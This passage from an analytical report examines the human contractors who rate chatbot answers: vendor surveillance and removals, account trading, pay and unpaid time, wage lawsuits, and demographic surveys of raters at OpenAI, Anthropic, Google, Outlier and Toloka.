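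Vendors also monitor the rater's computer. Mercor uses Insightful, which takes a few screenshots an hour while the timer runs, according to Mercor's *Account Security and Conduct*. Outlier uses a similar tool, Hubstaff. Screenshots help vendors check that someone was working, but not how well that person judged the responses.

On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria over Outlier's tracking and identity checks. Scale rejected the complaints, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators had not found any wrongdoing when *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reported on the complaints a week later.

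Raters can be removed for poor work, for breaking a rule or because a project ends. Mercor's *Project Offboarding* lists missed deadlines and substandard work as grounds. Before removing someone, a project lead may set a "trial sprint" with specific expectations. The project team's decision is final, and Mercor's support staff can't overturn it. iMerit, another vendor, removes people when it detects plagiarism or chatbot use during selection but lets them appeal, according to its *AI Training & Integrity*.

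Vendors sometimes remove people by mistake. Business Insider found Scale AI spreadsheets, open to anyone with the link, that marked contractors as "high quality," "low quality" or "cheating." TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that other spreadsheets listed people Scale had "mistakenly banned." The share of removals that were mistakes is unknown. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an Outlier worker says they earned $20 to $30, then were suspended for an unspecified policy violation and not paid.

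Other removals are unrelated to the quality of a rater's work. Katya joined several hundred people writing questions, ideal answers and grading criteria for Mercor, which canceled the project within days of her start. A few days later Mercor offered her a different job, scoring chatbots' conversations with real users. The introductory call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed.

The threat of removal may push the labels of those who stay toward reviewers' taste, much as an agreement test does. Bianet describes raters with mortgages and debts who worried that a single poorly scored task would end their contract. A rater in that position has a reason to choose the answer a reviewer is likely to prefer, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

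### Who is behind the account

All this screening applies to the person who opened the account, who may not be the one doing the work. People use someone else's account mainly because Outlier pays people in richer countries more for similar work. Someone in Kenya can earn more on a Canadian's account, even after giving the owner a share.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found Facebook and WhatsApp groups that traded accounts for Outlier, Prolific and other platforms. Posing as a Spanish resident, its reporters met a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an Outlier account in the resident's name. He used a residential proxy, which makes a connection appear to come from a home in Spain and is harder to detect than a VPN. The verification code arrived on a Spanish phone, and the reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID. The man said he prepared ten accounts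 a day for work.

The reporters also advertised for people to work on an account for 40% of its earnings. Six Kenyans responded. One had been working on a Canadian account whose owner gave him half the earnings, and another showed evidence of doing mathematics tasks on an Italian account. So many Kenyans may have responded because Remotasks, Outlier's sister platform, employed many people in Kenya before it left in March 2024.

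These reports show that people buy and sell rater accounts, but not how often. The people involved had reason to exaggerate, and some were swindlers. The reporters paid one seller $100 for an account, and he kept asking for more money without handing over the account. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access, and Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*. No vendor has published the share of its accounts used by someone other than the person who registered them.

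Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and investigates suspicious accounts. A Kenyan who ran a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Mercor allows one account per person and has blocked sign-ins through VPNs and proxies since July 17, 2026. But the workers AlgorithmWatch spoke to chose residential proxies because these get past such checks.

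A borrowed account doesn't always mean a bad label. A Kenyan with a good record in mathematics may be better at it than the Italian whose name is on the account. But the vendor's records will list the rater as Italian, so any count of raters by country based on those records will overstate the number in rich countries.

Raters can also have a chatbot do the work. Mercor's *LLM Usage Policy* lets raters use AI to help with grammar but not to judge models' answers or write justifications. Handshake AI's *Original Work and Prohibition on Usage of LLMs Policy* bans outside AI tools altogether.

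No one has published a rate of chatbot use among the raters who work for the big AI companies. The measured rates come from people who take part in academic research online, and most concern written answers:

- Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers, and 44 of the 100 who had collected written answers online said they had seen chatbot use. Among those with more than five years' experience the figure was 60%. This is the share of researchers who noticed it, not the share of workers who did it.
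- They also cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers use chatbots to produce text, and a study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions.
- Software that answers without any human is a separate problem. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents and found it in 11% to 16% of responses on Amazon's crowdwork site, Mechanical Turk, and at most 1% elsewhere.
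- *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that 6% to 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

The last two results conflict, possibly because the tests detect different things. The study with the low figures checked whether a program was operating the browser. A person who pastes a question into ChatGPT and copies the reply would pass that check but might fail a test of the answer itself. The study's lead author, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, which has an interest in online panels appearing free of AI-generated answers. He told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*) that in a trial, Prolific's checker had correctly classified all 125 AI-completed surveys and all 124 human ones.

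These rates may not carry over to preference labels. Raters who only click on the better answer gain less from using a chatbot than people who write a paragraph, but their cheating is also harder to detect because they leave no AI-sounding prose. Expert work also pays more, so raters have more to gain from cheating and more to lose if they are caught.

Agreement tests are a poor defense against raters who copy a chatbot's choices. In *Observational Equivalence*, AI models agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, while crowdworkers agreed with the coders less. A rater who copies a chatbot might therefore pass more easily than an honest one. The AI company would then pay human rates for a label that a model could have supplied for less than a cent, and would count it as a human preference. Screenshots may reveal a chatbot open in another window, but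 not one on a phone.

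## Where raters live and what they are paid

Vendors keep records of where their raters live but rarely publish them, and the records are unreliable because people buy and sell rater accounts. Most of the public evidence comes from job listings, surveys, lawsuits and workers who talked to journalists. Much of it concerns other data work, so evidence of data workers in a country does not necessarily mean that they supply preference labels.

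### Countries where people rate chatbot answers

One of the clearest cases is an Outlier worker in India, who told AlgorithmWatch that the job was to compare two answers from different AI models to the same prompt. AlgorithmWatch interviewed more than 50 people who worked for Outlier and its competitors, including people in the UK, Portugal, Germany, Argentina and the United States. Nearly all of them wrote prompts for chatbots or evaluated the answers. Evaluating can mean comparing answers, scoring them or only marking errors, so it is unclear how many of these people produced preference labels.

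Some of Outlier's raters presumably also live in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, where noyb filed privacy complaints against Outlier. The five freelancers behind the complaints write prompts, rank answers and annotate data, according to Clubic's French article *IA : des travailleurs de l'ombre portent plainte pour violation des règles*.

The evidence is most extensive for the United States, but it mixes several kinds of work. Google's raters at GlobalLogic judged Gemini's answers. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the main survey of US workers, covers a wider group. The Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 people between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Some checked a chatbot's answers for accuracy, tone and grammar. Others did work that only sounds similar, such as Kirn Gill II, a "search quality rater" at the vendor Telus who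 compares two versions of Google's search results.

Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups among the contractors who answered OpenAI's survey for InstructGPT, though their nationality doesn't establish where they lived. In November 2026 Outlier was advertising Tagalog work in the Philippines and Swahili work in Tanzania, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). Outlier works on chatbots, so these jobs probably involve judging answers. The Infobae article reports on an essay by Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who spent six years interviewing platform workers, most of them in Venezuela.

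The evidence for South Africa is weaker. LinkedIn lists hundreds and sometimes thousands of Mindrift postings there for "AI tutors" and "AI trainers", according to Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype*, but the postings did not promise work.

### Sama's workers in Kenya, and other data work

The best-known data workers in Kenya labeled harmful text for OpenAI and did not produce preference labels. According to TIME's January 2023 investigation, OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. It then sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some describing child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in detail. About three dozen workers read the passages and labeled the kind of harmful content they contained. OpenAI wanted the labels for a separate program that detects toxic text, which could stop ChatGPT from showing such text to users or remove it from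 the training data of later models.

TIME reported that OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and that workers took home $1.32 to $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Sama said the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and managers, and that workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax. Three workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. All four workers TIME interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early.

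The low wage is well documented, but only for a few dozen people doing one job in 2021 and 2022. Kenya probably has some preference raters, since people there work on borrowed Outlier accounts, but nobody knows how many. Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* describes another well-known Kenyan case, in which a judge in March 2023 temporarily blocked the dismissal of 260 Facebook content moderators.

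Most of the evidence from Venezuela concerns image labeling. Infobae retells Posada's story of Rogelio, who taught computing until the economic crisis and the pandemic left his family without an income. His 13-year-old son found that they could label pictures of cars and streets on two platforms, Hive and Remotasks. The boy earned 18 cents for a few hours' work, and Rogelio earned just over $2 on his first day. On their best day, in December 2020, they earned $20 for marking objects in people's homes. When that task disappeared in early 2021, their earnings fell below the $5 a week that Hive required for a payout. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) describes another Venezuelan, Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, who signed up with Appen as a college student while hoping for a job in the oil industry.

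According to AFP, most data labelers live in low-wage countries, though the industry is growing in America and Europe. AFP's claim covers every kind of labeling. Chatbot raters may be distributed differently, because judging a long answer, unlike drawing a box around a car, requires a good command of the language it is written in.

### What decides where the work goes

Language often determines where raters live. A company that wants its chatbot to write good Tagalog needs people who read Tagalog well, and most of them live in the Philippines. For English, a vendor can find fluent readers in Manila, Nairobi or Ohio, so cost matters more. Scale AI told Reuters that its rates reflect skills, project details and location, according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. A vendor that pays by location saves money by sending work to places where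 pay is lower, as long as the client accepts the labels.

Location also matters for professional raters, because a lawyer usually knows one country's law and a doctor usually learned one country's guidelines. A company that sells a chatbot to American hospitals has reason to hire American doctors even if doctors elsewhere charge less.

Many raters compete for tasks as they appear, so those whose time zones let them be awake at the right hour get more work, regardless of the quality of their labels. One Outlier worker in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that emails announcing new tasks sometimes arrived at around 1 a.m. and that the tasks were gone by morning. When it is 1 a.m. in Portugal, it is 5 p.m. in San Francisco, where Scale has its headquarters.

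Clients also worry about secrecy, because raters often see models before their release. Remotasks ended its hourly program in Venezuela in 2021 and left Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024. Infobae reports that Scale attributed the closures to "reinforced security protocols" and said it had given three weeks' notice. Scale later admitted that the Kenyan workers never received the notices because of "operational errors". It didn't say which client's rules, if any, had changed, so it is hard to tell how much security mattered compared with cost or falling demand.

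Equipment requirements can also limit where raters live. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a job listing from October 2026, is open to remote workers but requires a Mac running a recent version of macOS. Many people in poorer countries don't own a Mac.

### What vendors advertise

Job listings are the easiest source of pay figures to find, but they show only what was offered, and often only the top of a range. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects listings from the platforms' public job boards every hour. On December 4, 2026, it listed 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. For jobs open to US residents, the median advertised rate was $90 an hour for mathematics and science, and the same for red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses.

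Pay depends heavily on the platform. The table lists the lowest and highest median pay among platforms for several kinds of work, including jobs outside the US.

| Kind of work | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) |
| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) |
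| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) |
| Roles listed for English | $12 (OpenTrain AI) | $160 (Alignerr) |

In law, medicine and finance combined, Surge's advertised pay is 25 times that of Welo Data, the lowest-paying platform, partly because the two hire in different countries. Among jobs open to US residents, the widest gap in these fields is 12.5 times, between Surge at $300 and Volga Partners at $24. The jobs also differ in other ways, since one platform may want a law firm partner and another a recent graduate. The listings cover all AI training work, including writing problems and sample answers, and don't show how many people got each job.

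Mercor has given several figures for average hourly pay. Its website lists more than $95. In September 2026, Dagens PS found $111 on Mercor's page for experts and cited an estimate of about $125 from Foody, Mercor's chief executive. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reported about $105 the same month. These figures may be averages over listings, people or hours worked, which can differ widely. If a few specialists earn $250 an hour for a few hours while thousands of others earn $50, the average over listings could be far above what a typical contractor gets.

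Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors, $60 to $150 for lawyers and $60 to $180 for finance experts, according to Dagens PS. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reported an offer of up to $150 for poets in January 2026. The highest-paying Mercor listing in an Al Bayan article offered a psychiatry expert up to $350 to write clinical scenarios and grade AI answers by medical standards. Surge offered management consultants and investment bankers $300 to $500, and some listings for partners in venture capital firms reached $1,000. These listings are from the top of the pay scale, so they are of little use for estimating what other raters earn.

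General work on Mercor, such as reviewing AI-generated search results, pays around $50 an hour, according to Al Bayan. The MacBook listing offers $50 to $60 an hour, but its "generalist" must have a master's degree, completed or in progress, or a bachelor's from a "prestigious institution" plus two to three years' experience. At the advertised 10 to 20 hours a week, pay comes to $500 to $1,200 a week before tax. Under the contract, the project may end early.

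Outlier alone pays a wider range of rates. Infobae reports up to $180 an hour for US doctors, up to $12.50 for Swahili in Tanzania and up to $7.50 for Tagalog in the Philippines. Cook describes the doctors and the Tagalog speakers as doing the same work, but the cardiologists also design complex heart cases and review AI-written reports. The pay gap therefore reflects country, language and medical training together. Isolating the effect of location would require comparing two equally skilled Tagalog speakers, one in Manila and one in California.

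Payroll figures for the Philippines are higher. *Teaching AI to think* (Cunningham, 2026), an article by the payroll company Deel, cites $15 an hour for data annotators there and $100 for physicians. Companies that use Deel may pay foreign workers more than platforms that pay by the task, so $15 may be high. The article also counts more than 70,000 AI trainers worldwide at over 600 organizations at the end of 2025.

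### What raters report receiving

The US survey found a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mostly food aid and Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

Median pay was $14.60 for part-time employees, $21 for full-time employees and $20.50 for independent contractors. Contractors had to cover more costs from that rate, because in the US they pay both the worker's and the employer's share of payroll taxes and get no paid leave.

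Respondents found the survey through social media and worker networks, and the union that ran it wants to organize these workers, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The largest groups worked for Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Telus's search raters, whose pay Gill put at $12 to $14 an hour, probably lowered the median. The report gives contractors as 23% of respondents in one passage and 19% in another, so its finer breakdowns deserve some caution. But the $15 median fits the pay that individual workers describe in other sources, including John, a British literature student who started at $15 an hour at Outlier.

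Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has reported a higher rate for its annotators of 30 Canadian dollars an hour, a little over 20 US dollars. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* gives a US average of $31 an hour in early 2026 and a median between $25 and $33. The bottom quarter earned roughly $18.50 to $21, and the top tenth earned $100 or more. Mercor compiled these estimates from job sites such as Glassdoor and Indeed. The estimates cover everyone with the title of AI trainer, so the US survey's lower median may reflect its many search raters.

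Accounts of what experts were paid are rarer than advertised rates. Luca Sessini, an Italian lawyer, said legal projects started at about $80 an hour, according to Dagens PS. Arshom Foroutan, a doctor at Mercor, said the hourly pay matched a doctor's salary. Both were still working for Mercor and were describing good projects, so their accounts are no more typical than the angriest Trustpilot reviews.

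At the other extreme, the Indian worker, whom Outlier suspended and never paid, had worked about five hours a day for around three days for $20 to $30. If that covers all the hours, it comes to $1.33 to $2 an hour, about the same as Sama's wages. In April 2026 Finland's public broadcaster Yle reported on a company that advertised €26 an hour or more for labeling data in Swedish, while workers on LinkedIn described pay closer to €3, according to Dagens PS.

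The table puts the main figures side by side. Only the first row is known to exclude preference labeling.

| Pay per hour | Who | Year | Type of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.32 to $2 | Kenyans tagging toxic text at Sama | 2021–22 | Take-home pay, disputed by Sama | TIME |
| $4 to $7 | Outlier workers in Portugal, the US and Germany | 2025 | Workers' estimates, counting unpaid time | AlgorithmWatch |
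| Up to $7.50 | Tagalog work in the Philippines | 2026 | Advertised maximum | Infobae |
| $15 | US data workers | 2025 | Survey median | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| $31 | US AI trainers | 2026 | Average compiled by a vendor | Mercor |
| $50 to $60 | Generalists with good degrees | 2026 | Advertised range | Mercor |
| $111 | Mercor's experts | 2026 | Vendor's stated average | Dagens PS |
| Up to $180 | US doctors on Outlier | 2026 | Advertised maximum | Infobae |
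| $300 to $500 | Consultants and bankers at Surge | 2026 | Advertised range | Al Bayan |

Rates can also fall after someone starts. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 platform workers, and almost all described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay, according to Infobae. A designer who labeled videos for Meta earned $21 an hour until the project ended. Days later, the same work reappeared under another name at $16.

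Some platforms advertise one rate and pay another for part of the work. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend, a British mathematics student, who corrected models' reasoning for Outlier at an advertised $50 an hour. Half the assigned tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25 an hour. If both kinds of task took equal time, the friend averaged $37.50 an hour. Outlier also paid nothing for the time spent writing a problem if the model solved it too quickly.

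Time limits can cut pay too. Clubic reports that the freelancers in noyb's complaints were paid $20 an hour, with 20 minutes for each task, and that their pay was halved if they ran over. If the cut applies only to the extra minutes, a 30-minute task pays $8.33, or $16.67 an hour. If it applies to the whole task, the rate drops to $10 an hour.

### Counting the unpaid hours

A rater's real hourly pay depends on the unpaid time as well as the rate:

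effective hourly pay = rate × paid hours ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours)

Suppose a vendor pays $40 an hour, and a rater does 20 hours of paid work plus 10 unpaid hours of taking tests and waiting for tasks. The rater earns $800 for 30 hours, an effective rate of $26.67 an hour.

A 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, cited by AlgorithmWatch, found that they spent an average of 22.7 hours a week on their platform and were unpaid for 7.8 of them, or about 34%. John, a British student, did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training over three months. At $15 an hour for the paid work, he averaged $11.25 an hour overall, which is below the UK minimum wage. His advertised rate had been barely above it.

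In the US survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Thirty percent said they were paid for this time. For someone on the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours a week reduce effective pay from $15 an hour to $13.59, and eight reduce it to $11.76. Fifty-three percent of respondents said they were not paid for the tests that qualified them for jobs, and 56% of contractors were not paid for training.

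Twenty-two respondents had calculated their effective pay, and 73% of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point. People who suspect they are underpaid have more reason to do this calculation, so the share would probably be lower among all raters.

The formula counts an hour spent waiting for tasks the same as an hour spent taking a test. A rater who cooks dinner while waiting loses less than one who must watch the screen to claim a task before other raters do. Waiting time is therefore the most debatable part of any estimate, while unpaid training and tests are clearly work.

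### Lawsuits over status and unpaid time

The pay disputes in US courts are mostly about whether raters are employees or independent contractors. Employees, unlike contractors, generally have a right to the minimum wage and overtime pay. According to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the person runs an independent business doing the same kind of work. King & Siegel is a law firm that represents employees, but its reading of the second condition is hard to dispute, since Scale's business is selling the data that these workers produce.

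Steve McKinney, who worked for Outlier, sued Scale in December 2024. He alleged that Scale had promised $25 an hour but paid only a fraction of that, docked pay when tasks ran longer than its estimates, and moved workers to lower-paying projects without notice. Scale, its subsidiary Smart Ecosystem, the staffing firm HireArt and several executives agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle. They deny breaking the law and say the workers were independent contractors.

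The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 10, 2020, and February 28, 2026. The court approved it provisionally and scheduled a final hearing for October 30, 2026, but the judge had not ruled by November 17, according to Infobae. Up to about $4.2 million can go to lawyers. If they receive the full amount, at most $8.3 million is left for the workers before other costs. The case never went to trial, so the court didn't decide whether Outlier's raters are employees.

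Surge has faced a similar claim since May 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025), California annotator Dominique DonJuan Cavalier II alleged that Surge made annotators do unpaid training and set nearly impossible time limits that cut their pay. Surge did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

By April 2026 Mercor had faced three class actions in seven months over its use of contractors, according to Futurism. In November 2025 contractors said that Mercor had let them go and then offered them another project at a much lower rate. In *White v. Mercor*, a Texas case, the plaintiffs allege that Mercor sets rates, controls hours, watches screens and deducted hours before paying. Mercor asked the court to send the dispute to individual arbitration, where each worker would have to bring a separate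 claim. On November 12 the court ruled on that request and on a motion to dismiss, but it had not published the ruling by November 16, Infobae reports.

Morse (2026) reports in *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* that in July 2026 another proposed class action accused a company that recruits AI trainers of misclassifying thousands of college students and others as contractors while controlling their assignments, pay and methods. These are allegations, and even a ruling against the company on contractor status would not show that it paid every worker badly.

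Government enforcement has been weaker. The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale on May 9, 2025, the same day a former worker, Chloe Agape, filed another wage suit against the company, according to Gazetteer SF. Two months earlier, Scale had told TechCrunch that regulators misunderstood its work and that it offered Americans flexible opportunities. In Europe, Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français* reports that noyb also disputes that Outlier's workers are independent, although noyb's complaints rest on privacy law.

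### Why some raters value the work

Respondents to the US survey valued working from home and choosing their hours, and many wanted to stay in the job if the pay and conditions improved. Thirty-four percent reported a disability. One GlobalLogic contractor had caught COVID three times at an on-campus job, with worse lasting symptoms each time, and went back to working online to avoid another infection. A Telus worker in Virginia said the job "could be perfect" if the company dealt with some of the problems. Others had made friends with colleagues.

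The pay can also be better than the alternatives. The mathematics student on Outlier earned more there than from tutoring, even with the lower rate for reviews. Victoria, the communications expert in Bianet's article, enjoyed watching her earnings rise on the screen until the client cut the time for each task. Peter Valdes-Dapena, an automotive journalist with more than 20 years at the same job, was among those Mint met through Mercor. After a layoff in 2024, Valdes-Dapena had spent months applying for full-time jobs without success.

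Flexibility matters more to people with few other options. AlgorithmWatch found that the work particularly attracts single mothers and women who care for elderly relatives, because they can fit it around their families. Mira Wallis, a migration researcher in Berlin, told AlgorithmWatch that many still struggled to combine work and family. Cook reports that one woman Posada interviewed had to stay at home during the pandemic because of a health condition and feared losing what she called her only source of income. Raters in that position may accept unpaid hours that a well-paid professional would refuse, so low pay probably affects who stays in the pool.

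## The age, sex, ethnicity and education of raters

Few organizations have asked raters for demographic information. The best-known figures come from a voluntary, anonymous survey that OpenAI sent to InstructGPT's contractors, and only 19 of about 40 replied. Of those, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. Half were men, 44% were women, and 6% chose "nonbinary / other".

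### What 19 replies can support

The nationality percentages fit 18 answers rather than 19, so one person must have skipped the question. With 18 answers, 22% is only four people and 17% is three. Seven other nationalities, including Albanian and Zimbabwean, had one person each.

Chance alone can move such small numbers a long way. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true shares that could plausibly produce the observed one. If k people out of n gave an answer, p = k/n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

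(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For four people out of 18, it runs from about 9% to 45%.

| Answer | People | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 4 of 18 | 22% | 9% to 45% |
| American | 3 of 18 | 17% | 6% to 39% |
| Woman | 8 of 18 | 44% | 25% to 66% |
| Under 35 | 14 of 19 | 74% | 51% to 88% |
| University degree | 17 of 19 | 89% | 69% to 97% |

The survey is good evidence that most of the contractors had degrees and fair evidence that most were under 35, but it isn't enough to determine whether Filipinos outnumbered Americans.

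The intervals also assume that the respondents were drawn at random from a much larger group, but the whole group was about 40 people, and the respondents chose to reply. If we assume nothing about the 22 or so people whose nationality is unknown, the group could have included from 4 to 26 Filipinos, or 10% to 65%.

The contractors who didn't reply may have been less happy with the job. OpenAI sent a satisfaction survey along with the questions about age and nationality, and also reported 19 replies to it. All 19 were glad they had done the work, and 17 thought the pay was fair, while the other two were neutral. It would be surprising if none of the 40 contractors had a complaint, so those who disliked the work or had already left were probably less likely to answer. The replies were anonymous, so it is also unknown whether these 19 ranked most of the answers or only a few.

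Ten of the 19 contractors called themselves Southeast Asian, although only four gave a Southeast Asian nationality, all of them Filipino. The published list of ethnicities has no entry for South Asians, so the Bangladeshi and Indian contractors may have chosen Southeast Asian as the closest match.

People still cite the survey as if it covered OpenAI's whole workforce. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) describes OpenAI's annotators as "predominantly Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals (50% of all crowd workers)". The survey, three years old by then, found eight such people, 44% of those who gave a nationality. Chalkidis found no later figures, and OpenAI has since used other vendors, so the people who rate its current models may be quite different.

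### What Anthropic and Google published in 2022

Anthropic also surveyed the raters who worked on an early assistant and got more replies. These raters, all based in the US, chatted with a model and chose between two answers at each turn. They picked the more helpful answer in most conversations but the more harmful one when red-teaming, and Anthropic used the red-teaming choices to train its reward model to penalize harmful answers.

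*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) divides the raters into two groups. About 30 "select" workers, roughly half from Upwork and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, regularly got the high-priority tasks. The general group came from Mechanical Turk, worked less regularly and mostly did red-teaming. Anthropic surveyed both groups, and almost all the select workers seem to have replied.

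| | Select workers (28 replies) | General workers (115 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 46% | 52% |
| Under 35 | 46% | 25% |
| White | 68% | 82% |
| Asian | 11% | 3% |
| Black | 4% | 9% |
| Hispanic | 4% | 1% |
| College or graduate degree | 71% | 64% |

The select group was younger, but it had only 28 people, so most of the other differences between the groups could be due to chance. Anthropic had picked its select workers from Mechanical Turk for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't screen them for agreement with its researchers. Selecting people for their writing probably favors those with more schooling, although the gap in degrees between the two groups is small.

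The table counts each person once, however many labels they supplied. When Anthropic chose its select workers, about 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 50 of 324 workers made some 80% of the attacks. The 115 replies in the general column come from these 324 workers, about two-thirds of whom didn't answer. Anthropic kept the replies anonymous and couldn't match them to anyone's work, so the 50 or so who made most of the attacks could have been older, more often male or less educated than the table suggests.

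None of the 115 raters was under 25, probably largely because Anthropic invited only people with Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification. According to *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023), that rule excludes everyone who joined after 2019, because Amazon no longer awards the qualification. A rater who was 22 in 2022 would have had to join as a teenager.

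Anthropic warned that its crowd had changed during the project, and it has since turned to vendors such as Surge and Snorkel. There is therefore no reason to expect Claude's current raters to match the early crowd described in the 2022 survey.

Google surveyed the raters who worked on LaMDA, a chatbot model that came before Gemini. In the US pool that judged whether answers were safe, 46% were women and 77% had a college degree, including two-year degrees, according to *LaMDA* (2022). The pool was 41% White, 27% Black, 15% Hispanic, 11% Asian and 13% American Indian or Alaska Native. People could appear in more than one group.

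LaMDA's pool was much more varied than Anthropic's, though both companies were using American crowdworkers at about the same time. Native Americans make up only a few percent of the US population, so 13% is surprisingly high. Google may have recruited for variety, or some people may have filled in the form carelessly. A safety judgment also works as a preference label only when one answer passes and another fails, so LaMDA's pool is less representative of preference raters than Anthropic's. The survey also predates GlobalLogic's AI raters.

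### The 914 Outlier annotators

The largest survey of chatbot workers covers 914 US annotators on Scale AI's platform Outlier. Oxford Economics, a consulting firm, ran it in October 2025 for Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025). Scale paid for the study, and Oxford Economics consulted the company when preparing the questions.

Oxford Economics emailed the survey to a random selection of Outlier's US annotators, who could answer anonymously. It then dropped replies that contradicted themselves, gave the same response throughout or left more than 5% of the questions blank. Random invitations are better than posting a link in a workers' forum, but the study gives no response rate, so we can't tell whether the 914 were most of the people invited or a small fraction.

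Women made up 58% of respondents and men 39%. The largest age group was 35 to 44, and 31% were under 35. About two-thirds were White, 14% Asian, 13% Black and 9% Hispanic, with some people in more than one group. English was the main language of 84%, and 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, including about 41% with a master's or a doctorate.

Annotation was a side job for many of them. Twenty-three percent had a full-time job elsewhere, 15% were self-employed, 10% were full-time parents or caregivers, and 7% were students. Among those with other work, the most common field was education and training, at 19%.

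Scale AI sells the judgment of educated people, so it benefits from a high share of graduates among its raters. That is a reason to look closely at the method, but the result is plausible because Outlier aims its advertisements at educated people.

It is unclear how many of the 914 respondents supply preference labels. When asked which area they had contributed to most, 21% said language, 18% creative writing and 13% generalist projects. People in any of these areas might compare answers all day or only write prompts. A few respondents clearly did something else, such as the 3% who worked mainly on voice and audio.

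The survey also counts respondents equally, however many hours they work. Thirty percent worked fewer than 10 hours a week, while 9% worked 40 or more. Assuming that respondents worked the midpoint of their band of hours, or 45 hours in the top band, the 47% who worked at least 20 hours did about three-quarters of the total. If caregivers or freelancers work more hours than people with full-time jobs, as the study found, their views carry more weight in the data than their share of respondents suggests.

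### Surveys in Latin America

For *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean*, Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 workers in 16 countries on the crowdsourcing platform Toloka. They sampled by country so that no country would be overrepresented, but 36% of respondents lived in Venezuela and only 24% in Brazil, which has several times Venezuela's population. The sample therefore resembles the platform's workforce more than the region's adults.

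Forty percent of the raters were aged 25 to 35 and 28% were 18 to 25. The oldest was 60. Thirty-one percent had a bachelor's degree, 13% an associate degree and 25% vocational training. Exactly half were women, which looks like the result of a quota, although the researchers describe setting targets only for countries. If there was a quota, the figure can't be used to estimate the share of women on Toloka.

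Only 35% of respondents mainly labeled data. The others tested software, answered surveys or translated, and the researchers don't identify which respondents, if any, compared chatbot answers. They also state that the 100 people surveyed are not a representative sample of the region's crowdworkers. The survey is better evidence of who joins crowd platforms in Latin America than of who trains chatbots there.

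Women made up a larger share in a smaller study. Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, surveyed 30 annotators in Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela between May and August 2025 and reports that 68.8% were women. With 30 or fewer respondents, only 11 out of 16 gives that percentage, so about half of those surveyed probably didn't answer the question or didn't see it. The 95% Wilson interval for 11 of 16 is 44% to 86%.

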